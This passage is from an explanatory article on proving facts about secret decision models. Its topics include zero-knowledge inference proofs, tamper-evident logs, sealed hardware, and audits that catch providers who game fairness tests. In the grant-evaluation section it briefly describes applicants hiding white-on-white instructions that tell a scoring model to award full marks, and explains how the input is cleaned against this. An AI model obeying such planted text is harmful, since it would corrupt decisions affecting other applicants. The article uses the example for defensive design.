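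4. It sends the applicant this proof and the opening keys for their own data and result. The applicant checks the proof, and checks that it refers to the same rule that the lender committed to at the start.
5. If the applicant sues, the court can order the lender to open the rule. It confirms that the file matches the published commitment and reruns the decision.

Step 4 gives the refused applicant two things that an ordinary letter doesn't. They can see the data behind the decision, such as the two missed payments on their record, and contest any mistakes. They also know that the lender judged them by the same secret rule as every other applicant whose proof refers to that commitment.

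Step 5 deals with the swapped model. Officials in many parts of the United States have made a similar swap with voting machines, replacing certified software with newer, uncertified versions. If they had committed to the certified version and had to prove that the machines ran it, anyone could have noticed the swap.

The lender can also prove facts about the rule itself, for example that the result would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. The proof covers a second run of the decision with the gender changed. Proofs about large machine-learning models require much more computation.

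None of this works if the program draws on random numbers that it doesn't record, because nobody can then reproduce its decisions.

### A lottery that officials can't rig

Kroll and colleagues' main example is the American diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year. It attracts enormous interest. Bonneau (2017), in *Public randomness, blockchains, and delay functions*, quotes the owner of an Ethiopian web café whose business doubled during the application season. Some applicants suspect that the State Department favours certain people, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think the visa was a reward for helping the United States. In the 2012 lottery, the department announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

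Publishing the software would not settle these doubts. It appears to get its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. An official could rerun the draw until a friend won. An employee who picks the lender's refused applicants for a second review could do the same. With 100 places and 4,500 refusals, getting a friend picked would take only about 45 attempts on average.

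The first part of the remedy is to calculate all the random choices from a single starting number, the seed, so that anyone with the seed can repeat the draw. The second is to make sure that nobody can choose the seed:

1. Before applications open, the department publishes commitments to its software and to a secret random number.
2. After applications close, it commits to the complete list of entries in a fixed order.
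3. At a public ceremony, officials draw a second random number, for example with numbered balls.
4. The software combines the two numbers into a seed and ranks the entries. The department then proves in zero knowledge that the committed software, list and secret number produce the announced result.

Suppose a lottery has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9. The department has committed to 7, and the ceremony produces 5. The sum is 12, whose last digit is 2, so entry 2 wins. An official who wanted entry 4 to win would have needed the ceremony to produce 7, but nobody could know the ceremony's number when the department made its commitment. Somebody who rigged the balls would not know the department's number. The draw is therefore fair as long as at least one of the two numbers is truly random and the two sides don't collude. The department might still refuse to finish a draw whose result it disliked,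 so an outside body should hold a copy of its secret number.

Each source of randomness has a history of problems. An employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets. The 1969 draft lottery, a physical draw of birthdays, called up a disproportionate number of men born in certain months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes fresh random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because the institute once standardised a random number generator with a backdoor that the National Security Agency very likely exploited. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend mixing several sources, possibly including a number from each applicant.

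Fake entries are harder to prevent. Suppose an official adds 10,000 invented people to 90,000 real applicants for 1,000 visas. A fair draw will give about 100 visas to people who don't exist, and the official can pass these on to friends. It is difficult to prove that a list contains no extra names. Kroll and colleagues suggest looking to research on verifiable elections for methods.

### Tamper-evident logs

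The lender receives 10,000 applications a year and needs to keep its commitments where it can't secretly alter them. It could publish them all, but a hash tree lets it publish a single value instead.

Suppose the log contains four records. The lender hashes each one to get $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. It then hashes $a$ and $b$ together to get one value, and $c$ and $d$ together to get another. It hashes those two values together to get the root, which it signs and publishes. To prove that the third record is in the log, the lender gives the applicant $d$ and the combined hash of $a$ and $b$. The applicant hashes their record to get $c$, hashes $c$ and $d$ together, hashes the combined hash of $a$ and $b$ with the result, and checks that this produces the published root. If the lender later changed any of the four records, the root computed from them would no longer match the published one.

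An applicant needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for 10,000 records, and this number grows very slowly as records are added. If each new root also includes the previous one, altering a record from last March would change every root published since.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) describes a prototype of such a log for credit decisions, tested on 10,000 simulated applicants. Each record fixes the applicant's data, the prediction, feature attributions and a counterfactual explanation. The lender therefore cannot switch to a more convenient explanation after an applicant complains, but it can still choose a convenient one when the record is created.

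Some of the paper's performance figures are doubtful. It reports that checking a record takes only three hashes because its tree has 32 branches at each point, but three is the number of levels. A checker may need up to 31 neighbouring hashes at each level, or about 70 altogether. The paper also reports a much higher speed for one processor thread than for 32 working together. Even at the lower speed, the program would prepare a year of the lender's records in under three seconds, so computing time is no obstacle to keeping such a log.

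A dishonest lender could still keep two logs and show one root to applicants and another to the regulator. The simplest defence is to publish the root where everyone sees the same copy. Independent witnesses can also sign each root. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2016) describes one method for doing this.

### Secret court orders and secret laws

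Some public bodies have to keep secret even the fact that they made a decision. In 2016 American law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for user data, concerning 57,392 accounts. Such requests are often backed by court orders, which judges frequently seal, forbidding the company to tell the user so that suspects don't find out. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts often forget to lift them. Abuse can also go unnoticed. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor suspected of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

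Frankle and colleagues designed a public log for this process. When a judge signs an order, the court posts a commitment to the order and the date its seal expires. When the agency asks a company for data, it posts a commitment to its request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Outsiders can check the proofs immediately and can demand that the court open the order when the seal expires.

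The designers had to decide how much a proof should reveal. If the agency proves that the email address in its request matches the one in a particular order, outsiders learn which judge approved the surveillance and when. The agency can instead prove that the address appears in one of the last 1,000 orders. In tests, producing a proof took a couple of minutes at most, and checking one of these broader proofs took about a third of a second.

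Judges could also publish national statistics without revealing their own figures. Each judge would split a count, such as the number of orders sent to Google, into 12 random-looking numbers that add up to it, and send one to each of 12 regional appeal courts. The appeal courts would then jointly calculate the national total, and could learn an individual judge's count only if all 12 colluded. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds.

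The scheme has two weak points. First, setting up the proofs requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions generate the numbers together, so that only one of them needs to be honest. The second and more serious weakness is collusion between the agency and the company. If an agency logs one request and sends another, the company can report it, but if the two collude, they can post nothing to the log. The scheme relies on trial judges to ask whether evidence has a matching log entry, so this check doesn't cover surveillance that never leads to a trial.

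In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) consider cases in which the rules themselves are secret. In their scheme, an agency proves that its hidden records comply with hidden rules. The agency can't backdate records and has to account for any it deletes. This would reassure people who fear that officials ignore the rules, but not people who fear that the rules are bad, since they still couldn't read the rules to object to them.

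These schemes were proposals or prototypes when they appeared. In *MIT CSAIL's cryptographic system encourages transparency w/public log of data requests* (2018), Stephen Smith, the federal magistrate judge whose criticism of sealed orders inspired the court log, hoped that "this proof of concept becomes reality". It is unclear whether any court or agency has since adopted such a scheme. In 2026, Kareem and Çeliktaş still listed use in a working institution as a future step.

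### Bad rules, false records and missing decisions

A lender can keep a cryptographic commitment while consistently applying an unjust rule or using a faulty definition of fairness. In Kareem and Çeliktaş's proposal, an institution commits in advance to a diagram of how gender may affect its decisions and marks the forbidden routes. An auditor then measures how many decisions would change if gender acted only through those routes. In simulated data with direct discrimination against women, 43% of decisions would change. When the diagram left out the direct route, the measured share fell to about 1%. The institution could have committed to either diagram, and the cryptography would have worked equally well.

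A proof also doesn't show that the data are true. If a lender's records wrongly list two missed payments for an applicant, the lender can still correctly prove that its rule refuses people with two missed payments. The applicant can spot this error because they receive their own data. They are less likely to spot a mistake in data they can't check, such as a score the lender bought from a credit bureau.

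The lender could also leave decisions out of the log. If it gave each applicant a numbered receipt on arrival, a missing number in the log would reveal a missing decision. But receipts may not reveal a loan that an employee approves for a friend outside the system, since neither of them has a reason to report it. To find such loans, an auditor would have to compare the approvals in the log with the loans the lender paid out.

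All of these protections depend on people checking. If the lender altered 100 records at random and one applicant in 100 checked their own record, the lender would have a 37% chance of going undetected. If one in 20 checked, the chance would be below 1%. Few applicants will verify a cryptographic proof by hand, so a consumer organisation or regulator would have to provide software that does it for them. An applicant whose check fails also needs a court or regulator with the power to make the lender open its records.

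## Can a provider prove facts about a model it keeps secret?

Once the lender has committed to its secret model, it can use zero-knowledge proofs to establish facts about the model without revealing it. Outsiders might want proof of any of these claims:

- The committed model made this particular decision.
- The model has a certain accuracy, or keeps the gap between two groups below a certain limit.
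- The lender trained the model in a certain way, on certain records.
- The model that the lender uses today is the one an auditor approved.

A proof of one claim doesn't establish the others. The lender could prove that its committed model refused an applicant even if that model were wrong half the time, and a model proven accurate might have been trained on records the lender had no right to use.

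Proving the claim about today's model takes little extra work once the lender can prove single decisions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company. An auditor tests the company's model and certifies the commitment to it, and each customer later receives a proof that the certified model decided their insurance claim.

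### Turning a model into arithmetic

Proof systems work on additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that a provider must first rewrite its model as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of such operations in which each result feeds into later ones. The provider scales fractions up to whole numbers, so a weight of 0.37 might become 37. As in a Pedersen commitment, the system keeps only remainders after division by a prime number.

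Suppose one small part of a neural network at the lender multiplies two inputs, 4 and 2, by the secret weights 3 and 5 and adds the results. The output should be 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22. The auditor knows the inputs but not the weights. A method called the sumcheck protocol, which Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe as a building block of modern systems, would check the output like this:

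1. The lender draws a line that equals the first weight at $z=0$ and the second at $z=1$, which is $w(z)=3+2z$. The line for the inputs is $x(z)=4-2z$.
2. It sends the auditor the product of the two lines, $g(z)=12+2z-4z^2$.
3. The auditor checks that $g(0)+g(1)=12+10=22$.
4. The auditor picks a random value of $z$, say 7, and calculates $g(7)=-170$.
5. The lender reveals that $w(7)=17$ and proves that this agrees with its commitment to the weights. The auditor calculates $x(7)=-10$ and checks that 17 × (−10) = −170.

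If the lender had claimed an output of 23, it would have had to send a different formula in step 2. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of $z$, so a random choice among billions of values would almost certainly expose the lie. With more inputs, the two sides repeat the exchange, and each round halves the number of products left to check, so a million products take about 20 rounds. A system that hides the weights also has to mask values such as $w(7)$, because each one reveals a little about the weights.

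The auditor doesn't know the values in the middle layers of a real network, so the check starts at the final score and works backwards. It turns a claim about one layer's outputs into a claim about the previous layer's outputs, until only the applicant's data and the committed weights remain.

Different numbers can leave the same remainder. If the prime were 23, scores of 37 and 60 would both leave 14, and the lender could pass off a refusal as an approval. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which makes the calculations fast, but the sums inside a large model can exceed it. The system therefore also has to prove that every value stays within a safe range.

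### Why non-linear steps are expensive

Between its layers, a neural network applies nonlinear functions to the numbers. The simplest, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. No short series of additions and multiplications can determine whether a number is negative. The same difficulty arises when the lender checks a score against the 60-point cutoff, and at every split in a decision tree.

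The usual solution is a lookup. The system publishes a table of inputs with their correct outputs, such as −2 with 0, −1 with 0, 1 with 1 and 2 with 2. The lender then proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) in a language model with 32 billion parameters, or about 43 million per token. One step that needs lookups is softmax, which uses exponentials and a division to turn scores into proportions. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove this step with a combination of lookups and ordinary arithmetic constraints.

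### What a proof of one answer costs

Sanjaya and colleagues measured an existing system, zkGPT, on the small language model GPT-2. A proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores, about 1,560 times as long as the answer itself, which took 94.55 milliseconds. Adding cores beyond the first 16 hardly helped, because the program spent its time waiting for data from memory.

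zkComposer divides the model into blocks of layers, and optionally the text into sections, and proves the parts at the same time. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so a dishonest provider can't change those values at the boundary. Splitting the work this way made proving up to 6.84 times faster. Even at that speed, proving an answer would take more than 200 times as long as generating it.

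Proofs also take longer for larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that with 32 processor threads and just 16 tokens, a proof took about 104 seconds for GPT-2 small, 222 for medium and 526 for large.

Newer systems run on graphics processors (GPUs) and handle much larger models. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, which they tested on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second.

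| System | Model | Speed | Time compared with an ordinary answer | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 64 tokens in 147.7 seconds on 192 processor cores | About 1,560 times | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second on one GPU | About 72 to 94 times | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 41 to 50 times | No |

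The ratios are only roughly comparable, because each team measured ordinary answers on its own equipment and software. Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a client can check a FlashProve proof in about 17 seconds without a GPU. The provider also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, which it does once for roughly 16 million requests.

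The two large systems prove different things. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as proving that a committed model produced each response. But Solberg points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random choices that chatbots usually make among likely words, or detects when the provider has cut a reply short. A Sable proof checks every token, the random choices and where the reply stops.

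Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Suppose the lender used a language model to read applications of 4,096 tokens each. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents a proof, proving all 10,000 decisions in a year would cost only $640, but two years of proofs would be enough, by Solberg's estimate, to reveal the weights. FlashProve avoids this leak but proves a narrower statement about each reply.

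### The proof may describe a slightly different model

Providers normally run language models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which the computer adds them. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs, even though the researchers always took its most probable next word. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, so these proof systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

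Solberg's replacement for Qwen2.5-32B has the same most probable next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The differences don't necessarily make it perform worse. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But such differences could still move a lender's score from one side of 60 points to the other.

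Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider that serves the original model but uses the whole-number replacement for proofs will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. Solberg's solution is to serve customers the whole-number version too. The auditor then has to test that version and can't rely on results for the original. A lender with a points scorecard avoids the problem because its model already uses whole numbers.

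Song would instead leave the provider's software as it is. The provider records intermediate values while it answers, commits to them and afterwards proves only a random sample of the steps, with an allowance for rounding. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, a check of $k$ random steps finds at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k$$

With 20 samples, a provider that did half the work wrongly would go undetected about once in a million attempts, and one that did a tenth wrongly would go undetected 12% of the time. Song's default is 315 samples, because a dishonest provider could keep retrying in private until a sample missed its errors. Even then, the guarantee allows just under half the computation to be wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also samples the work, layer by layer, on models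 with up to 70 billion parameters, but reports only one run at the largest size.

Sampling should catch a provider that sends customers' questions to a cheaper model, since nearly all the computation is then wrong. It protects the lender's applicants less well, because an employee who wanted to refuse someone could run the whole model correctly and change a single word at the end. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

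### Proving accuracy and fairness

The lender can prove how accurate its model is by running it on a set of test cases inside the circuit, comparing each result with the correct one and counting the matches. It can prove a demographic parity gap by counting the approvals in each group. The proof reveals either the total or only that the gap is below, say, five points, without showing the auditor the weights.

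Liang and colleagues designed a procedure for proving facts about a language model that its provider keeps secret. The auditor chooses what to measure, the provider commits to the model, and the auditor then reveals the test questions. The auditor could measure how well the model predicts text, how differently it performs for two groups, or how often it refuses dangerous requests. The team timed only the main operations, each separately. Proving these took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, so a proof for a complete model would take longer.

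A test before launch doesn't show how the model treats later applicants, so *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) extends proofs of fairness to a system in use. The provider answers its clients almost as quickly as it would without proofs. In a later audit, it proves that a sample of those answers came from the model it committed to. The sample size barely depends on how many answers the provider has given.

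If 100 of the lender's 10,000 results for the year were false, 500 random checks would almost certainly find at least one, just as they would find altered records in a log. The same number of checks would work about as well on a million records if 1% were false. If half of the 10,000 applicants belong to group B and all 100 false results concern them, the reported approval rate for the group would be off by two percentage points.

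### Proving how a model was trained

Training is far harder to prove than a single answer, because training repeats the calculation many times and adjusts the weights after each round. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one round of training for VGG-11, a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 rounds would take about 104 days.

ZKAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), shows what such a proof makes possible. At the lender, it would work as follows:

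1. The lender publishes commitments to its loan records and to the trained weights.
2. It proves that training on those records, with a model design that everyone can see, produces those weights.
3. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program that takes the records and the weights as inputs. It might count how many of the loans went to group B, or check whether the records include a particular person.
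4. The lender returns the answer with a proof that the program ran on the committed records and weights.

Without step 2, the lender could commit to a clean set of records and train its model on a different set. The designers tried the system on image recognition and recommendation models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives costs ranging from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for a thorough counterfactual audit, which tests how the results would change if the inputs or data were different.

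ZKAudit reveals the model's design, and it offers no protection if somebody has tampered with the records themselves.

Liang and colleagues also call their method a proof of training, but it proves only how well the finished model does on the auditor's questions, so the work it requires doesn't grow with the length of the training. An auditor can use it to check what a model can do, but not whether the lender used stolen data.

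### Sealed hardware

A provider can also run the calculation in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which code it ran. The processor encrypts the memory inside, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens there. The attestation contains a hash of the software. Anyone can compare it with the hash of the program they expected and check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

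Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this for tests that neither side has to show the other:

1. The provider can first compress its model inside the sealed environment, which signs a statement that links the compressed version to the original.
2. The provider loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads an encrypted test program and test data. The environment runs the test and publishes the result, signed together with hashes of the model and the test.
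3. When a customer later asks a question, another sealed environment loads the model only if its hash matches the tested one. The customer gets the answer with a signed link to the test result.

The prototype ran an eight-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors, because the team's chosen hardware couldn't seal a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 2.2 times that of unsealed processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their own prices show that the second figure leaves out the cost of the sealed environment. With that included, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, against $0.12 on a GPU, or about 48 times as much. The prototype was therefore no cheaper, relative to an ordinary answer, than Sable's proofs. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with sealed GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price.

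The model also had to be compressed to fit into limited memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. As with the whole-number models, a customer has to ask which version the auditor tested.

### An attested record for each decision

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to individual decisions by a public agency. The agency uses a language model to help score research proposals, and a human panel makes the final decision. The agency keeps the model's scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. But rejected applicants want evidence that the agency applied the rules it had approved.

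For each proposal, the sealed environment signs a record that links five things:

- a hash of the file that the applicant submitted
- a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read
- a hash of the model and the scoring rules
- the time
- the resulting scores and comments

The two hashes are needed because applicants can hide instructions in a file, such as white text on a white background telling the model to give full marks. A program strips out hidden material and logs anything suspicious, but it could also remove a paragraph that would have helped the applicant. The cleaning happens outside the sealed environment, so the attestation alone doesn't prove that it was done honestly. An appeals board would have to repeat the cleaning on the original file and check that it got the same text.

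The lender could produce the same kind of record. A refused applicant could then show a court that the lender's model received "two missed payments" as input when the application listed none. Bicakci adds that the record certifies which model, rules and input the agency used, but not that the evaluation was fair or correct.

In April 2026, Bicakci considered cryptographic proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. Seven months later, Solberg was proving the answers of a model that size for a few cents. Choosing hardware over cryptographic proofs only because it costs less may therefore soon look outdated.

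### What each approach asks people to trust

| Approach | What people have to trust | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the whole calculation | The cryptography, and the program that checks the proof | Whether the whole-number version matches the model in use |
| Proof of a random sample | The same, and the provider's published limits on rounding errors | Errors in a small share of the work |
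| Trusted execution environment | The chip maker, its secret keys and its security updates | Whether someone has broken into the sealed hardware |
| Repeating the calculation | Someone independent who has the weights | Small differences caused by rounding |

Relying on secure hardware requires more trust than relying on cryptographic proofs. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed environments, for example by observing side effects such as memory use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false result less likely, but it increases the risk of theft because breaking any one of the chips is enough to steal the model.

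Proofs also depend on people doing their work correctly. The FlashProve team used Lean, software for checking proofs, to verify the mathematics of its protocol. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match, and someone has to compare them by hand.

Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs make the most sense for audits on demand. A supervisor might, for example, ask a bank to prove that an approved model produced a particular risk assessment from approved data. They consider sampling or sealed hardware more realistic for a service that answers millions of questions. Lending is closer to the first case because the lender makes fewer than 30 decisions a day, each decision matters a great deal to the applicant, and it is acceptable for a proof to arrive a few minutes after the letter.

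In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use. Fifteen relied on technology already on the market, but they were ready for use only if the operator cooperated, and none was adequate against a state with strong technical abilities. A regulator therefore can't assume that a product that reassures willing customers will also work against a lender with something to hide.

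False data remain a problem, as they do with commitments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trusted system can show where a program got its data, such as from a particular credit bureau, but not that the data are correct.

### A valid certificate for a bad model

A proof that a model was accurate on test data doesn't show how it will perform for everyone else, which is what the public cares about. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model passed a certified audit with more than 99% accuracy, then got less than 30% right on fresh examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked, and the committed model really had achieved that score on the auditor's data, but the provider had been able to learn the data before it fixed the model.

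Luck and colleagues found similar gaps for certificates of fairness and of privacy protection. They also examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if auditors used public test data, as the schemes' designers seemed to intend. The other three resisted the problem, including OATH, which keeps checking the answers given to real clients.

This weakness is a problem in ordinary audits, because auditors often use public test sets or tell the provider in advance what they will ask. Suppose a regulator sends the lender 2,000 sample applications and gives it a month to prepare. A certificate that the gap on those applications is below two points would then be weak evidence of the gap among next year's 10,000 applicants, even though nobody could forge the certificate.

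### Fix the model first, then choose the test

The remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on what to measure and what counts as a pass.
2. The provider commits to its finished model.
3. The auditor collects fresh test data, independent of both the model and its training data, and only then reveals them.
4. The provider proves the committed model's result on those data.
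5. The auditor certifies the commitment, and every later decision comes with a proof that refers to it.

Luck and colleagues prove that a model which passes such an audit also has the certified property in use, up to a small error, as long as the cases it meets come from the same population as the test data. The reason is statistical. For a model fixed in advance and $n$ fresh cases drawn at random, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured accuracy can stray from the true one:

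$$P\bigl(|\text{measured}-\text{true}|\ge\epsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With 2,050 cases, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by three percentage points or more is at most 5%. The chance that a model with 30% accuracy would score 99% is negligible. The formula does not apply if the provider chose the model after seeing the cases, however many cases there are.

Each set of test data works only once, because the provider sees it during the test. Luck and colleagues conclude that auditors need a continuing supply of new data, which a provider's earlier customers or a public benchmark can't offer. Hiding the data from the provider even during the test would let an auditor reuse it, but that requires other methods.

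An auditor can easily measure a lender's gap in approval rates on fresh data, such as next month's applications, because this requires only the lender's decisions. Accuracy is harder to measure because it takes years to learn who repaid. The auditor could use records of completed loans from other lenders, provided the audited lender has never had access to them, but those borrowers may differ from its own applicants.

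The population can also change after the test. Amsterdam's welfare model treated the two groups almost equally on its test data and then showed the opposite bias on new applications. A commitment made before the test would not have prevented that, so a lending model's certificate should expire, and the lender should have to pass a new test to renew it.

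## What if the provider knows it is being audited?

Any test of the lender, including one it takes to renew a certificate, is useful only if the auditor gets the same answers an ordinary applicant would. But regulators usually announce their audits and send their queries through a special channel. The lender could then do what researchers call fairwashing, either by running a fairer model on that channel than it uses for the public or by changing some answers before sending them.

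The auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether the lender has changed them. If the lender approves 60% of the test applicants in both groups, it may have a fair model, or it may have an unfair one and have changed 20 answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only one source of answers can't detect manipulation if the altered answers meet the fairness limit. Yan and Zhang's adaptive queries don't solve this, because their guarantee covers only models that agree with the answers given in the audit, and a lender that lied is using a model that disagrees with them.

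Access to the model's internals helps an auditor a little, as Goyal and colleagues found. A lender can't switch models after the test if it commits to one beforehand and proves that every later decision came from it. An auditor with neither internal access nor these proofs needs another way to find out what the lender tells everyone else.

### Volkswagen and Meta

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the worst of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. The EPA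 then stopped relying exclusively on laboratory tests, according to the retail trade association NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

In 2024 Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, to see how well the company was dealing with scams. According to internal documents reported by Reuters (Carrier Management, 2025), Meta staff worked out what people in Japan were searching for and removed the scam advertisements that those searches returned. The stated aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Japan did not introduce the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta denies misleading anyone and points out that it removed the advertisements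 from its platforms as well as from the library.

That is a fair point, and it makes the case different from Volkswagen's, because Meta did delete the scams it found. But once Meta was cleaning up the regulators' searches, they could no longer tell from the results how many scams remained elsewhere. On 3 December, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had done too little to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejects that finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

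### Check questions

An auditor can catch altered answers by including some applications whose outcomes they already know. For example, applicants may have shared their decision letters with the regulator. If the lender's answer in the audit differs from the letter, the regulator has a reason to investigate.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the probability of catching a dishonest provider this way:

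$$P(\text{detected})=1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

Here $n$ is the number of applications in the audit, $m$ is the number of answers the provider alters, $k$ is the number of check questions, and $q$ is the probability that the provider can't recognise a check question. The expression in brackets is the chance that one check question reveals nothing, and raising it to the power $k$ gives the chance that all $k$ questions reveal nothing.

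Suppose the regulator sends 200 applications from each group, and 50 of the 400 are check questions that the lender can't recognise, so $q$ = 1. To erase its ten-point gap, the lender has to turn 20 of group B's refusals into approvals. The regulator will then catch the lender with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the regulator allowed a gap of nine points, the lender would need to alter only two answers, and the chance of catching it would drop to 22%.

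| Largest gap allowed | Answers the lender must alter | Caught with 10 check questions | Caught with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40% | 92% |
| 5 points | 10 | 22% | 72% |
| 9 points | 2 | 5% | 22% |

Cheating is also easier when one group is small. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from group B, each altered answer would move the group's approval rate by 2.5 points. Four altered answers would erase the gap, and 50 check questions would detect the cheating only 39% of the time.

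The value of $q$ depends on how the regulator builds the audit. If the regulator mixes 50 real past applications with 350 invented ones, the lender can look up the real ones in its records and answer those truthfully. If all 400 are past applications, the lender can't tell which applicants' letters the regulator has seen.

Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could also get the known answers by crowdsourcing. That seems risky, because a crowd can judge the right answer, but an honest provider's model sometimes gets it wrong. Even a mismatch with a letter doesn't prove that the lender lied, because it may have updated its model since.

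### The oblivious audit

Godinot and colleagues try to make cheating harder by hiding which answers the auditor reads. At the lender, their audit would work like this:

1. The regulator and the lender agree on a candidate set of, say, 2,000 past applications.
2. The lender runs its model on all of them and publishes a commitment to the answers.
3. The regulator picks 400 at random, including its check questions, and reads only those answers. The lender can't see which ones it reads.
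4. The regulator calculates the gap and compares the check questions with the letters.

Step 3 uses private information retrieval, a method for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. Suppose the lender has four answers and the regulator wants the third. The regulator picks a secret number, 7, and sends a pair of numbers for each answer. The top number is random, and the bottom number is seven times the top one, plus or minus a small error. For the third answer, the regulator also adds 50 to the bottom number. All calculations keep only the last two digits.

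| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top number | 13 | 58 | 22 | 35 |
| Bottom number | 92 | 5 | 3 | 46 |
| The lender's answer | Approved | Refused | Approved | Approved |

The lender adds up the pairs for its approved entries and returns the totals, 70 and 41. The regulator multiplies 70 by 7 and keeps the last two digits, 90. It subtracts 90 from 41, wrapping around at 100, and gets 51. This is close to 50, so the third answer was an approval. If it had been a refusal, the lender would have left out the third pair and the regulator would have got 2, which is close to zero. The lender could break this small example by trying all 100 possible secrets. Real systems use many secret numbers at once, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

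Hiding the sample doesn't expose a lie by itself, since the lender can falsify answers throughout the candidate set. The benefit is that it has to falsify a larger share of them. A random sample may show a bigger gap than the whole set does, so a provider that wants to be confident of passing must push the gap below the limit by a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues prove that a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

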